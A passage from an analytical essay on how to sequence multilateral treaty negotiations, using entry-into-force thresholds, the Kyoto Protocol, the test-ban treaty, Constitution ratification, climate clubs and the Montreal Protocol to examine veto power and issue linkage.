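When one party's agreement harms the other, the organiser prefers to start with the strong party instead. If membership is worth only 6 to each party when both join, the organiser ends up with 10 by starting with the strong party and 6 by starting with the weak one. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (2017), gives the example of a large country making trade agreements with several smaller ones. If the smaller countries export competing goods, an agreement with one makes an agreement less valuable to the others.

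Lax and Sebenius advise getting the easy parties to agree first when parties benefit from one another's agreements. Münster and Reisinger find that this often serves the organiser but can reduce the total gains, in some cases to almost nothing. When parties benefit very greatly from one another's agreements, the organiser may do better by approaching the strong party first. Simultaneous talks can also be best for the organiser when parties benefit from one another's agreements, because each party cannot see that the other talks have failed.

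The main version of the model assumes that a party without an agreement is unaffected by the other's agreement. That assumption fits a group that shares market access better than one that reduces a global danger, although Münster and Reisinger report that their results also hold when outsiders are affected. The model's assumption that agreements can't be reopened may matter more for treaties, since governments can renegotiate terms when circumstances change. A government that wants a treaty for its own sake may also care more about the total gains than about its own share, which would strengthen the argument for approaching the strongest bargainer first.

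### Starting small to keep obligations deep

The choice of first members also affects what a treaty requires. Political scientists call an agreement deep if it makes members change their behaviour a great deal. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom study admission standards and the order and speed with which an organisation admits states. They argue that a large organisation that begins with a few committed members tends to become deeper than one that begins with many.

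Suppose five states want to cut a pollutant by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent respectively, and a majority vote sets one target for all members. If all five start together, the target is 30 per cent, the middle preference. If the three states that want the largest cuts start alone, the target is 40 per cent, and the other two must then decide whether to join at that level.

The result also depends on how members can change the target. If a simple majority is enough, the two late joiners can vote with the state that wanted 30 and lower the target back to 30. If a change needs four votes, they cannot, and the target stays at 40. Staged admission therefore protects a deep agreement only if the rules also make the agreement hard to weaken.

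Staged admission and easy-first recruitment both start with willing states. An easy-first campaign that wants quick signatures may weaken a treaty to attract early members, while the founders in staged admission set demanding terms and accept slow growth. The six founders that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, for example, probably agreed to closer economic integration than a group that included more reluctant neighbours would have accepted.

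*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* provides some evidence from a statistical model of how the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, affected trade between countries. Both institutions had their greatest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect became statistically insignificant as more joined. This is consistent with newcomers making an agreement shallower, though the countries that joined later may also have differed from the founders in other ways. The finding gives less support to admitting countries in stages, because the trade system grew that way and its effect still declined.

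Another objection is that the supposed choice between many members and deep obligations comes from requiring the same of every state. If a treaty can set different targets for different states, a reluctant state can join with a modest target without weakening anyone else's. Such a treaty is harder to negotiate, and committed members may resent the leniency, but it avoids leaving out the states whose behaviour matters most. If one of the two reluctant states in the example caused most of the pollution, a 40 per cent cut by the other three would achieve little.

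### The American states, 1787–90

The ratification of the United States Constitution looks like a clear example of easy-first sequencing. The existing agreement among the thirteen states required unanimous consent to any change. According to Macmillan's *The People Debate Ratification*, the drafters knew that Rhode Island would refuse, so they declared that approval by conventions in nine states would be enough. The Constitution would apply only among the states that ratified it.

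| State | Date of ratification | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7 December 1787 | 30–0 |
| Pennsylvania | 12 December 1787 | 46–23 |
| New Jersey | 18 December 1787 | 38–0 |
| Georgia | 2 January 1788 | 26–0 |
| Connecticut | 9 January 1788 | 128–40 |
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 |
| Maryland | 28 April 1788 | 63–11 |
| South Carolina | 23 May 1788 | 149–73 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 |
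| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 |

Some of this order was deliberate. James Madison, a leading supporter, wrote to allies in the main state capitals and coordinated plans to hold conventions at favorable times, according to *Ratification of the Constitution*. But willing states also finished faster. Delaware's convention met second but ratified first because its delegates all agreed and needed only three days, according to Teaching American History's *The Six Stages of Ratification*. Georgia wanted protection from Spanish Florida and from Native American nations on its borders, so it had reason to ratify regardless of what Delaware did.

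Another Macmillan textbook chapter notes that Massachusetts was the first state where ratification met serious difficulty, and that the election of its delegates had favoured the Constitution's opponents. Its convention narrowly approved the Constitution while recommending amendments. The political scientists Evelyn Fink and William Riker studied this tactic and, according to a *Comment* on Riker's work, found that supporters attached an informal promise of later amendments to a formally unconditional ratification.

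The distinction mattered because five states had already ratified. If Massachusetts had made its consent conditional on amendments, those states would have had to reconsider, and opponents elsewhere could have demanded different changes. An informal promise met some of the objections without reopening the text. Every later state except Maryland followed its example and recommended amendments, so the concession that won over Massachusetts became available to the rest.

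Supporters of the Constitution also changed the timetable when they expected to lose. New Hampshire's convention met in February 1788, but supporters lacked the votes and arranged an adjournment. When the delegates returned in June, eight states had ratified, and New Hampshire became the ninth. An early defeat there might have encouraged opponents in Virginia and New York. An essay in Chronicles claims that a somewhat different order of conventions would have produced a less ambitious constitution. Nobody can test this, but the close votes in several large states make it plausible.

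The clearest evidence that earlier ratifications influenced a later one comes from New York, where opponents of the Constitution had won more than two-thirds of the convention's seats. During the debates, the delegates learned that New Hampshire and then Virginia had ratified, so New York now had to choose between joining the new union and staying outside it. Melancton Smith, a leading opponent, still thought the Constitution was badly flawed, but said Virginia's decision had ended his hope of getting amendments before the new government began. He voted to ratify, and the motion passed by three votes.

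Momentum had less effect on North Carolina, which declined to ratify in August 1788 even though eleven states had already joined. It ratified over a year later, once Congress had proposed amendments. Rhode Island held out until the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it, and even then ratified by only two votes. The easy states helped to bring in New York, but the last two states needed concessions or threats as well.

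### Four referendums in 1994

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Norway negotiated membership of the European Union at the same time, and each held a referendum on the terms. They voted in order from the most favourable electorate to the least. Supporters in the Nordic countries hoped that a yes vote in Finland would help the yes campaign in Sweden, and that a yes in both would help in Norway.

| Country | Date in 1994 | Share voting yes |
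|---|---|---|
| Austria | 12 June | 66.6% |
| Finland | 16 October | 56.9% |
| Sweden | 13 November | 52.3% |
| Norway | 27–28 November | 47.8% |

Support fell with each vote, as it would have if the countries had voted in order of existing support. The results alone therefore can't show whether the earlier votes raised support in Sweden or Norway. Norwegians had also rejected membership in 1972, when 46.5% voted yes. Any boost from the three approvals in 1994 was too small to change Norway's result.

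Norway had less to lose by staying out than New York did. Since January 1994 it had belonged to the European Economic Area, which gave its companies access to most of the European market without full membership. Its neighbours' decisions did not take this access away. Many Norwegians also wanted to keep control of fishing and farm policy, and oil income made the economic case for joining less pressing. Sweden's vote did little to change these reasons.

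In 1972, Denmark voted by referendum to join the European Communities even though its neighbour Norway had voted against joining a week earlier. About 63% of Danish voters were in favour.

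## Entry-into-force thresholds and the states that can block them

An entry threshold protects governments that ratify early from being bound alone, but it also lets reluctant states block the treaty by not ratifying. The higher the threshold, the more members the treaty must have when it takes effect, and the fewer refusals it takes to block it. If ten states negotiate a treaty that needs six ratifications, five refusals block it. If it needs nine, two refusals are enough, and if it needs all ten, any one government has a veto.

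Negotiators nearly always accept some risk of a veto. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites an analysis that found a negligible number of international environmental treaties without a threshold. *Reaching for the Threshold* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2025) describes thresholds as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. How much a threshold reduces that uncertainty depends on what it counts.

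### Four types of threshold

| Type | Example | What blocks entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | International Criminal Court: 60 states | Too few ratifications, whoever they come from |
| Share of a quantity | International Jute Study Group: 60% of the jute trade | Refusal by states with more than 40% of the trade |
| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: 44 states | Refusal by any state on the list |
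| Mixture | Kyoto Protocol: 55 parties and 55% of industrialised states' emissions | Failure to meet either condition |

When a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, any state can take another's place, so no single state can block it. About 190 states could have joined the International Criminal Court, so it would have taken more than 130 refusals to keep its statute from reaching the required 60 ratifications. The statute took effect in July 2002 without the United States, China, Russia or India. However, early ratifiers know how many partners they will have but not which ones, so a government worried about a particular rival gets little reassurance from 60 ratifications by other countries.

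A share threshold gives more weight to the states that matter most to the problem. Whether one of them has a veto depends on which others have refused to ratify. If the treaty needs ratification by states that account for T per cent of some quantity, and states with R per cent have refused, any remaining state with more than 100 − R − T per cent can block it alone. With a threshold of 55 per cent and no refusals, a state needs more than 45 per cent to block the treaty. If states with 30 per cent refuse, it needs only more than 15 per cent. When a few states account for most of the quantity, as with the computing power behind frontier AI, one of them may have a veto from the start.

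Requiring ratification by a list of named states offers the most precise assurance, since each government can insist that its rivals are on the list. It also lets any listed state block entry into force, no matter which other countries ratify. According to Gerber and colleagues, the convention protecting the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic required ratification by all the bordering nations.

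Mixed thresholds combine these conditions. The whaling convention of 1946 needed ratification by six of its 14 signatories, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kohnz 2006, *Ratification quotas in international agreements*). Like the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement on climate change required a minimum number of countries and a minimum share of emissions. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also required a minimum number of countries, but its share was of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

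### Conditional ratification of the Hours of Work Convention

A government that finds a treaty's threshold too weak can attach a condition to its ratification. Several European governments tried this with the Hours of Work Convention, which the first International Labour Conference adopted in Washington in 1919. The convention limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. It needed only two ratifications and took effect in June 1921.

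Two ratifications did little to reassure a government whose factories competed with larger neighbours. If France kept to 48 hours a week while Germany and Britain did not, French goods might become more expensive than German and British ones. Austria, Italy, Latvia and France therefore ratified conditionally between 1924 and 1927. France's ratification would take effect only once Germany and Britain had also ratified. Neither did, so France was never bound, although it had passed its own eight-hour law in 1919.

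France's condition let Germany and Britain block France's obligations by refusing to ratify, but the convention remained in force among the states that had ratified unconditionally. If the treaty itself had required both countries to ratify before it could enter into force, their refusals would have stopped it for everyone.

Private conditions can also block one another. Suppose state A will be bound only after state B is bound, and B only after A is. Both want the treaty, but neither condition is ever met. A common threshold avoids this problem because every ratification counts towards it immediately, including ratifications by states that would not have agreed to go first. If the treaty needs two ratifications, A and B can each deposit one, and both become bound on the same day.

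### The Kyoto Protocol and Russia's veto

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emission targets for industrialised states. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries had no targets and could count towards the 55 parties, so the first condition was fairly easy to meet. Iceland became the 55th party to ratify in May 2002.

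The second condition was harder to meet. A table attached to the conference report fixed each state's share of emissions. The United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. In March 2001, the new US administration announced that it would not ratify the protocol. The following table uses the official emissions figures to show the largest share the other states could reach without the United States.

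| Industrialised states that stay out | Largest share the others can reach | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

At first, no single country could block the protocol. The American refusal to join left only 8.9 percentage points to spare, and Russia was the only other country with a share larger than this margin, so it could now block the protocol alone. The European Union's 15 members could also have blocked it by acting together, but they were its main supporters.

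Japan could not quite block the protocol alone, but it could have done so together with Canada or Australia. At talks in Bonn in July 2001, Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia won generous credits for carbon absorbed by their forests. Japan ratified on 4 June 2002, and Australia announced the next day that it would not. If Australia had refused before Japan ratified, Japan could have blocked the protocol alone.

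The rules for measuring shares also mattered, because the table covered only the 34 industrialised states that had reported their emissions by the day the protocol was adopted. Ukraine, a large emitter with its own target, was not among them, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the total. By then more than 100 parties had ratified, but the industrialised states among them had only about 44 per cent of the emissions, and the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

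### What Russia sought and obtained

Russia's target was already generous. The protocol allowed it to emit as much between 2008 and 2012 as it had in 1990, but its emissions had fallen by roughly a third as industry collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union. Russia could expect to meet the target without new cuts and to sell its unused allowances to other countries. The American refusal gave Russia a veto, but it also removed the largest likely buyer of those allowances.

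Russia obtained its first clear concession at the climate talks in Marrakesh in November 2001. The Bonn agreement had let it claim credit for about 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year from managing its forests. Russia asked for more, and the other parties raised its limit to 33 million tonnes. This weakened the protocol, because Russia could sell more allowances without reducing emissions further.

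At the Johannesburg summit in September 2002, Russia's prime minister said the country would ratify soon, but it did not. Over the next year, Russian officials asked for assurances that other countries would invest in Russia and buy its allowances. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol and said in December 2003 that Russia would not ratify it in its current form.

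Russia was also negotiating to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and needed the European Union's agreement. The EU wanted Russia to raise its low domestic gas prices, which it regarded as a subsidy to Russian industry, and to end the export monopoly of Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. In a deal reached in Moscow on 21 May 2004, Russia agreed to raise industrial gas prices from about $27 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010, still well below what European customers paid, and Gazprom kept its export monopoly.

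On the same day, Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to the protocol. He said Russia would move faster towards ratification. Parliament approved the protocol in October, and Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004. The protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

Putin's statement is strong evidence that the trade deal influenced when Russia ratified, but weaker evidence that the EU secured ratification through trade concessions. Russia stood to earn money from selling allowances, and it had already promised to ratify almost two years before the deal. The EU also had commercial reasons to settle, and it obtained a commitment on gas prices. The public record does not establish what terms the EU would have accepted without the protocol, so we cannot tell how much, if anything, it conceded for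 ratification.

The EU's agreement was also not enough to get Russia into the WTO. Russia still had to satisfy other members, including the United States, and joined only in August 2012. It had already given up its veto over the protocol, so it could not use that leverage again when the WTO talks slowed. A pivotal state that ratifies in return for a promise risks the promise being worth less than it hoped.

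### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the treaty, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

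The list was meant to assure Britain, China and Russia, among others, that they would not have to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India opposed the treaty and said that making its consent necessary for entry into force violated its sovereignty. After India blocked agreement in the Conference on Disarmament, supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. The adopted text still allowed India to block entry into force.

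By 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, far more than most treaties require. But nine of the 44 were missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.
- Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Russia later withdrew its ratification, saying it was matching the American position. Its withdrawal showed that states that have ratified can change their minds during a long wait for entry into force, which increases the number of ratifications still needed.

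The test ban still needs nine states to ratify before it can enter into force, while the Kyoto Protocol came to need only one. Once the other industrialised states had joined or refused, Kyoto's supporters could concentrate on Russia, and any concession that won its ratification would bring the protocol into force. If the test ban's supporters persuaded Egypt to ratify, eight states would still be missing. Egypt can therefore block the treaty, but it can't offer entry into force in return for concessions. The missing states can also wait for one another. Pakistan, for instance, has long tied its position to India's.

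Supporters have few ways around the threshold. Members can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force, so supporters cannot amend it first to shorten the list of required ratifiers. They could make a separate agreement among themselves, much as the drafters of the American Constitution avoided needing Rhode Island's consent, but it would not bind the states whose tests worry them most.

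The treaty has still had some effect. Its signatories fund an organisation in Vienna that has built a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. The network would probably not exist without the treaty. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because several nuclear states had stopped testing before it opened for signature.

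### How high the threshold should be

Economists have tried to work out the best threshold for treaties that provide a public good, which depends largely on why states might refuse to join. A high threshold is needed to prevent free-riding by states that would join if the treaty would fail without them, but it also means that a state that would refuse even then can block the treaty.

Kohnz's model includes both possibilities. Each country decides whether to emit a pollutant, which benefits that country but lowers every country's payoff by 1. The countries can join an agreement that requires its members not to emit. They first agree on the threshold for its entry into force. Each country then learns how much it benefits from emitting and decides whether to ratify.

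Suppose each of ten countries gains 4 by emitting, but its emissions make every country, including itself, lose 1. If all ten emit, each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6, and if none does, each has 0. With a threshold of ten, a country that refuses to ratify ends the agreement and gets −6 instead of 0, so all ten ratify. With a threshold of nine, a country that expects the other nine to ratify does better to stay out, because it gains 4 from its own emissions and loses only 1. Kohnz finds that the best threshold is 100 per cent when every country would prefer nobody emitting to everybody emitting.

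The answer changes if some countries gain so much from emitting that they would never ratify. Suppose each country has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 4 and a 30 per cent chance of gaining 12. A country that gains 12 will refuse even if this ends the agreement, since it gets 12 − 10 = 2 when everyone emits and 0 when nobody does. A threshold of ten would almost certainly not be met. The table assumes that countries decide at the same time, without knowing how much the others gain.

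| Entry threshold | Do countries that gain 4 ratify? | Chance that the agreement takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | 0% |
| 8 | Yes | 38% |
| 9 | Yes | 15% |
| 10 | Yes | 3% |

With a threshold of seven, a country that gains 4 has a 27 per cent chance of being pivotal if the others like it all ratify, and ratifying would then make it better off by 3. But there is a 46 per cent chance that the others will meet the threshold anyway, in which case ratifying would make it worse off by 3, so it stays out. With a threshold of eight, its chance of being pivotal is still 27 per cent, but ratifying would then make it better off by 4. The chance that its ratification is unnecessary falls to 20 per cent, so it ratifies. Kohnz's rule here is to choose the lowest threshold that still persuades the willing countries to ratify, which is eight.

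Real ratifications usually happen one after another, in public. Kohnz finds that this lowers the total expected gain when some countries will never ratify. Each decision reveals information that leads some countries to stay out when they would otherwise have ratified. For instance, a country that sees eight others have already ratified knows it can safely stay out. Kohnz could not determine the best threshold for this case. Her model also leaves out side payments, which might win over a country like Russia.

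Negotiators may not choose the threshold that is best for everyone. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) model countries that first set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Only some of the countries sign, and the threshold discourages them from leaving. Even countries that do not intend to sign may support the threshold, because they benefit from what the members do.

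A government's vote for a high threshold is poor evidence that it plans to join. In the model in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015), where countries differ from one another, requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with bargaining power over the rule can secure a lower threshold and free-ride. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large minimum memberships. This fits the model, because a high threshold makes it harder for powerful countries to leave the work to others.

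Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower threshold makes an agreement easier to reach. Players in groups of four decided whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute everything they had to a public good. If nobody contributed, each player kept 1 unit. If all four contributed, each received 1.6. If three contributed, they received 1.2 each and the fourth received 2.2. One version required all four players to join, and another required three. A third required all four at first, then lowered the requirement to three if that attempt failed.

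Groups that needed only three members formed slightly fewer institutions than groups that needed all four, though the difference was not statistically significant. Total earnings were higher in the two versions that began by requiring all four to join.

The players all had identical payoffs and earned more under a full agreement than under none. The experiment therefore tested free-riding, but not what happens when one party has a strong reason to refuse. India had such a reason to reject the test ban, and negotiators can't learn how to deal with objections like India's from an experiment with identical players. The third version tested by Gerber and colleagues may be more useful here. A treaty could begin with a demanding threshold and lower it after a fixed date, so that a determined opponent could delay the treaty but not block it forever. But potential free-riders would also know about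 the lower threshold and might wait for it.

Another approach uses two thresholds. In *Flexible Integration*, Harstad finds that the best rule of the kind he studies lets nobody go ahead below a minimum number of participants and makes participation mandatory above a second number. A union such as the EU could adopt this rule for its members, but an ordinary treaty can use only the minimum, since it cannot bind a state that refuses to join.

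A veto can persuade a reluctant state to take part. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* studies committees whose members cooperate voluntarily, and concludes that some members may need a veto when nobody can enforce the committee's decisions. Because this finding concerns decisions made after a group has formed, it suggests a possible compromise for treaties. Negotiators could offer an important state a veto over later rule changes, while keeping the entry threshold low enough for the treaty to take effect without that state.

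A lower threshold would have removed Russia's veto over the Kyoto Protocol. The states that had ratified by the end of 2002 accounted for almost 44 per cent of the emissions, so a 40 per cent threshold would have brought the protocol into force about two years earlier. But some of those states might not have ratified under that rule. Japan and Canada competed with countries that had no targets, and they would have had less assurance that other large emitters would join. The negotiators chose 55 per cent in 1997, more than three years before the United States announced that it would stay out.

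## Making it costly to stay outside

Once a treaty is in force, its entry threshold gives the states still outside no reason to join, and they can go on free-riding. Supporters can change this through issue linkage, making cooperation on one matter depend on cooperation on another. Members might refuse to buy certain goods from outsiders, tax imports from them, or reserve funding and technology for states that join. Each measure increases the advantage of being a member. If that advantage grows with membership and becomes large enough, the agreement can tip, meaning that once enough states have joined, the rest do better by joining than by free-riding.

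Trade is an obvious issue to link to an agreement on a global public good because governments find trade cooperation easier to enforce. A country can answer a partner's tariff with one that hurts only that partner, but it can't withdraw a cleaner atmosphere from just one country. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, study what happens when governments use trade cooperation to enforce cooperation on public goods. Members of an ordinary preferential trade agreement lower tariffs on one another's goods, while members of a coercive one raise tariffs on everyone else's. They expected raising tariffs to give members more leverage than lowering them, because tariffs were already low at the time.

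### The linked trade game

The model has N identical countries that all trade with one another. From each trading relationship, a country receives a payoff of *a* if it alone imposes a tariff, *b* if neither country does, *c* if both do, and *d* if only its partner does, where *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. Each country would most like to tax its partner's goods without facing a tariff in return, but both prefer free trade to tariffs on both sides.

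The countries also decide whether to contribute to a public good, with the same incentives as in McEvoy's model. If k others contribute, a contributor receives β(k + 1) and a non-contributor receives α + βk, so the gain from free-riding is always α − β.

Linkage joins the two decisions. Members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and tax goods from outside. Suppose first that outsiders can't retaliate. With k other members, the payoffs are:

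- for a member, β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)
- for an outsider, α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk

The two are equal when k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)].

Whether this number is a tipping point depends on how the free-riding gain compares with what a country would gain from its tariffs as the only member, (a − b)(N − 1), and what it would lose to tariffs as the only outsider, (b − d)(N − 1). The table gives one example of each possible game, for five countries and a free-riding gain of 3.

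| Only member's gain from tariffs | Only outsider's loss from tariffs | Type of game | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prisoners' dilemma | None |
| 4 | 1 | Chicken | Two |
| 1 | 4 | Coordination | None or all five |
| 4 | 4 | Cooperation | All five |

Only the coordination game can tip, and with these numbers it tips once three countries have joined. In the cooperation game, each country gains by joining whatever the others do, so supporters don't need to plan the order in which countries join. In the chicken game, the first two countries join because of the tariffs, but a third would lose more by contributing than it would save by avoiding two countries' tariffs.

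### What changes when outsiders retaliate

Barrett and Dannenberg expect outsiders to retaliate if they can, since a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return. A member then receives β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − k − 1), and an outsider receives α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + ck. The tipping point becomes:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/[2(b − c)]

A country that joins now gains free trade with the members but loses it with everyone outside. Joining can therefore be worthwhile only if more than half of the other countries are members, and the second term of the formula is the number of additional members needed to offset the free-riding gain. The chicken and cooperation games disappear. If free trade with every other country is worth less than the free-riding gain, the game is a prisoners' dilemma and linkage achieves nothing. Otherwise it is a coordination game.

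In their experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg set N at 5, α at 5, β at 2 and c at 0. With b at 3, which makes trade valuable, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so a country gains by joining once three of the other four have joined. With b at 1, it is 4/2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and a country needs all four. The payoffs are:

| Number of other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gains from trade: join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
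| High gains from trade: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Low gains from trade: join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Low gains from trade: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Full membership is best for everyone in both versions, but joining is risky. A government that thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of joining will expect two members on average, and with two members it does better outside. High gains from trade lower the tipping point, but they also increase the loss from joining alone, from 7 to 15.

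A well-timed side payment can help. If two countries have committed in the high version, a third loses 3 by joining. If supporters pay it slightly more than 3 to join, the last two members will then join without payment.

### Testing linkage in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the game with 400 students at two German universities, in groups of five. Each group first played five rounds in which trade and the public good were separate, so players received the free-trade payoff whatever they contributed. The group then voted four times on whether to link the two, playing five rounds under the result of each vote.

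In half the groups, which represented unilateral action, a single vote imposed the linked game on all five players, who remained free to contribute or not. In the other half, the rule worked like a treaty's entry threshold. Linkage needed as many votes as the tipping point required, which was three with high gains from trade and four with low gains, and players who had voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds.

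| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Average contribution in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High | Three, binding | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | One | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | Four, binding | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups tried linkage sooner when one player's vote could impose it, but they often failed to coordinate. With low gains from trade, these groups earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round after the first vote, less than the 11.3 they had earned before linkage. In 15 of the 18 cases where a single-vote group failed, it either kept failing or gave up on linkage. Groups that needed several binding votes took longer to start, but could still link later with little harm.

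Overall, the binding vote raised earnings when gains from trade were low and made no significant difference when they were high. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version with the same majorities but no duty to contribute afterwards, and it did no better than the single vote. The binding vote's advantage therefore seems to come from the commitment rather than from learning how others voted.

The experiment probably understates the harm from failure. Players who returned to the unlinked game regained free trade at once, whereas governments that have fought a trade war may keep their tariffs for years.

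### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal of this kind is the economist William Nordhaus's climate club, whose members adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus found that without penalties the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but that small trade penalties could make a large coalition stable.

Nordhaus's result depends on outsiders accepting the tariff without retaliating. He assumes that all countries agree to a rule against retaliation before the club forms. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that governments would keep such a promise, because fear of retaliation is what stops them from imposing tariffs in the first place. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) notes that most earlier studies also ruled out retaliation. It allows for retaliation and finds that, below a certain coalition size,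 retaliation weakens the incentive to be a member. This fits the formula above and means that a club is most vulnerable to retaliation in its first months, when it has few members.

Barrett and Dannenberg's second objection concerns sequencing. Nordhaus used a computer algorithm to find which coalitions would be stable. When it settled on full membership, his results did not show whether every country would gain by joining regardless of what the others did, or only once enough others had joined. If every country would gain regardless, the club could start with any of them. Otherwise, it would need a way to get enough countries to join at the same time, and Nordhaus mentions a grand founding conference as one possible way.

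Later estimates suggest that the threat of exclusion matters more than the tax itself. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that adding carbon taxes at the border to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4% of what an ideal global carbon price could. A club like Nordhaus's, which uses border taxes as a penalty that countries escape by joining, could achieve between 33% and 68%.

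Even a severe penalty may not bring in everyone. In the climate club that Bourany (2024) finds best, members put a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods, yet Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran stay out. Including these fossil fuel producers would require a lower carbon price for all members, and the extra participation isn't worth that reduction. Trade penalties can also weaken cooperation on trade. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) shows that if a government values trade and environmental policy independently, linking them strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other.

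### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have used linkage successfully at least once on a global problem. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers then put in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. It could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption had ratified it. It entered into force on schedule in January 1989, when its members accounted for about four-fifths of consumption.

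From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later banned exports to non-members too. The protocol also provided for a ban on imported goods that contained CFCs. As Dugoua (2021) notes, it included a threat to ban goods made using CFCs, which could have covered electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Members decided in 1993 that banning goods made using CFCs was impractical. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits, so the penalty was for using CFCs freely rather than for staying outside.

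The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the trade limits were meant to stop producers from relocating to countries outside the agreement. The limits also made staying out less attractive as membership grew. In 1989, a country without its own CFC factories could hope to buy from several non-members. A few years later it had hardly any suppliers left, and exporters of refrigerators were losing customers. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this as a tipping agreement, in which the entry threshold ensured that enough states would start together.

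The trade limits put less pressure on China and India because both could make CFCs themselves and had enormous home markets, where most households did not yet own a refrigerator. The original protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but neither country had joined on those terms. In London in June 1990, the members created a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

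Because the extra money depended on those two countries joining, the timing is good evidence that payment mattered, though it can't show whether the fund would have worked without the trade limits. Wider research suggests that payments and trade limits both increase participation. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) reviews studies of why states ratify environmental treaties. Some found that states were more likely to ratify a treaty that offered financial or technical help. Another compared six treaties and found that a country's level of trade affected ratification only for the treaties that restricted trade, including the Montreal Protocol.

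Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, which projects countries' earlier behaviour forward, estimates that production would otherwise have tripled over fifty years. However, the protocol had an unusual advantage because CFC producers could profit from the change to other chemicals. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls this a "best-case scenario" for them and contrasts it with methyl bromide, a pesticide that the same protocol phased out with more delay. The treaty's institutions were the same for both chemicals, which suggests that its rules do not fully explain the success with CFCs.

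### How far one ratification hastened another

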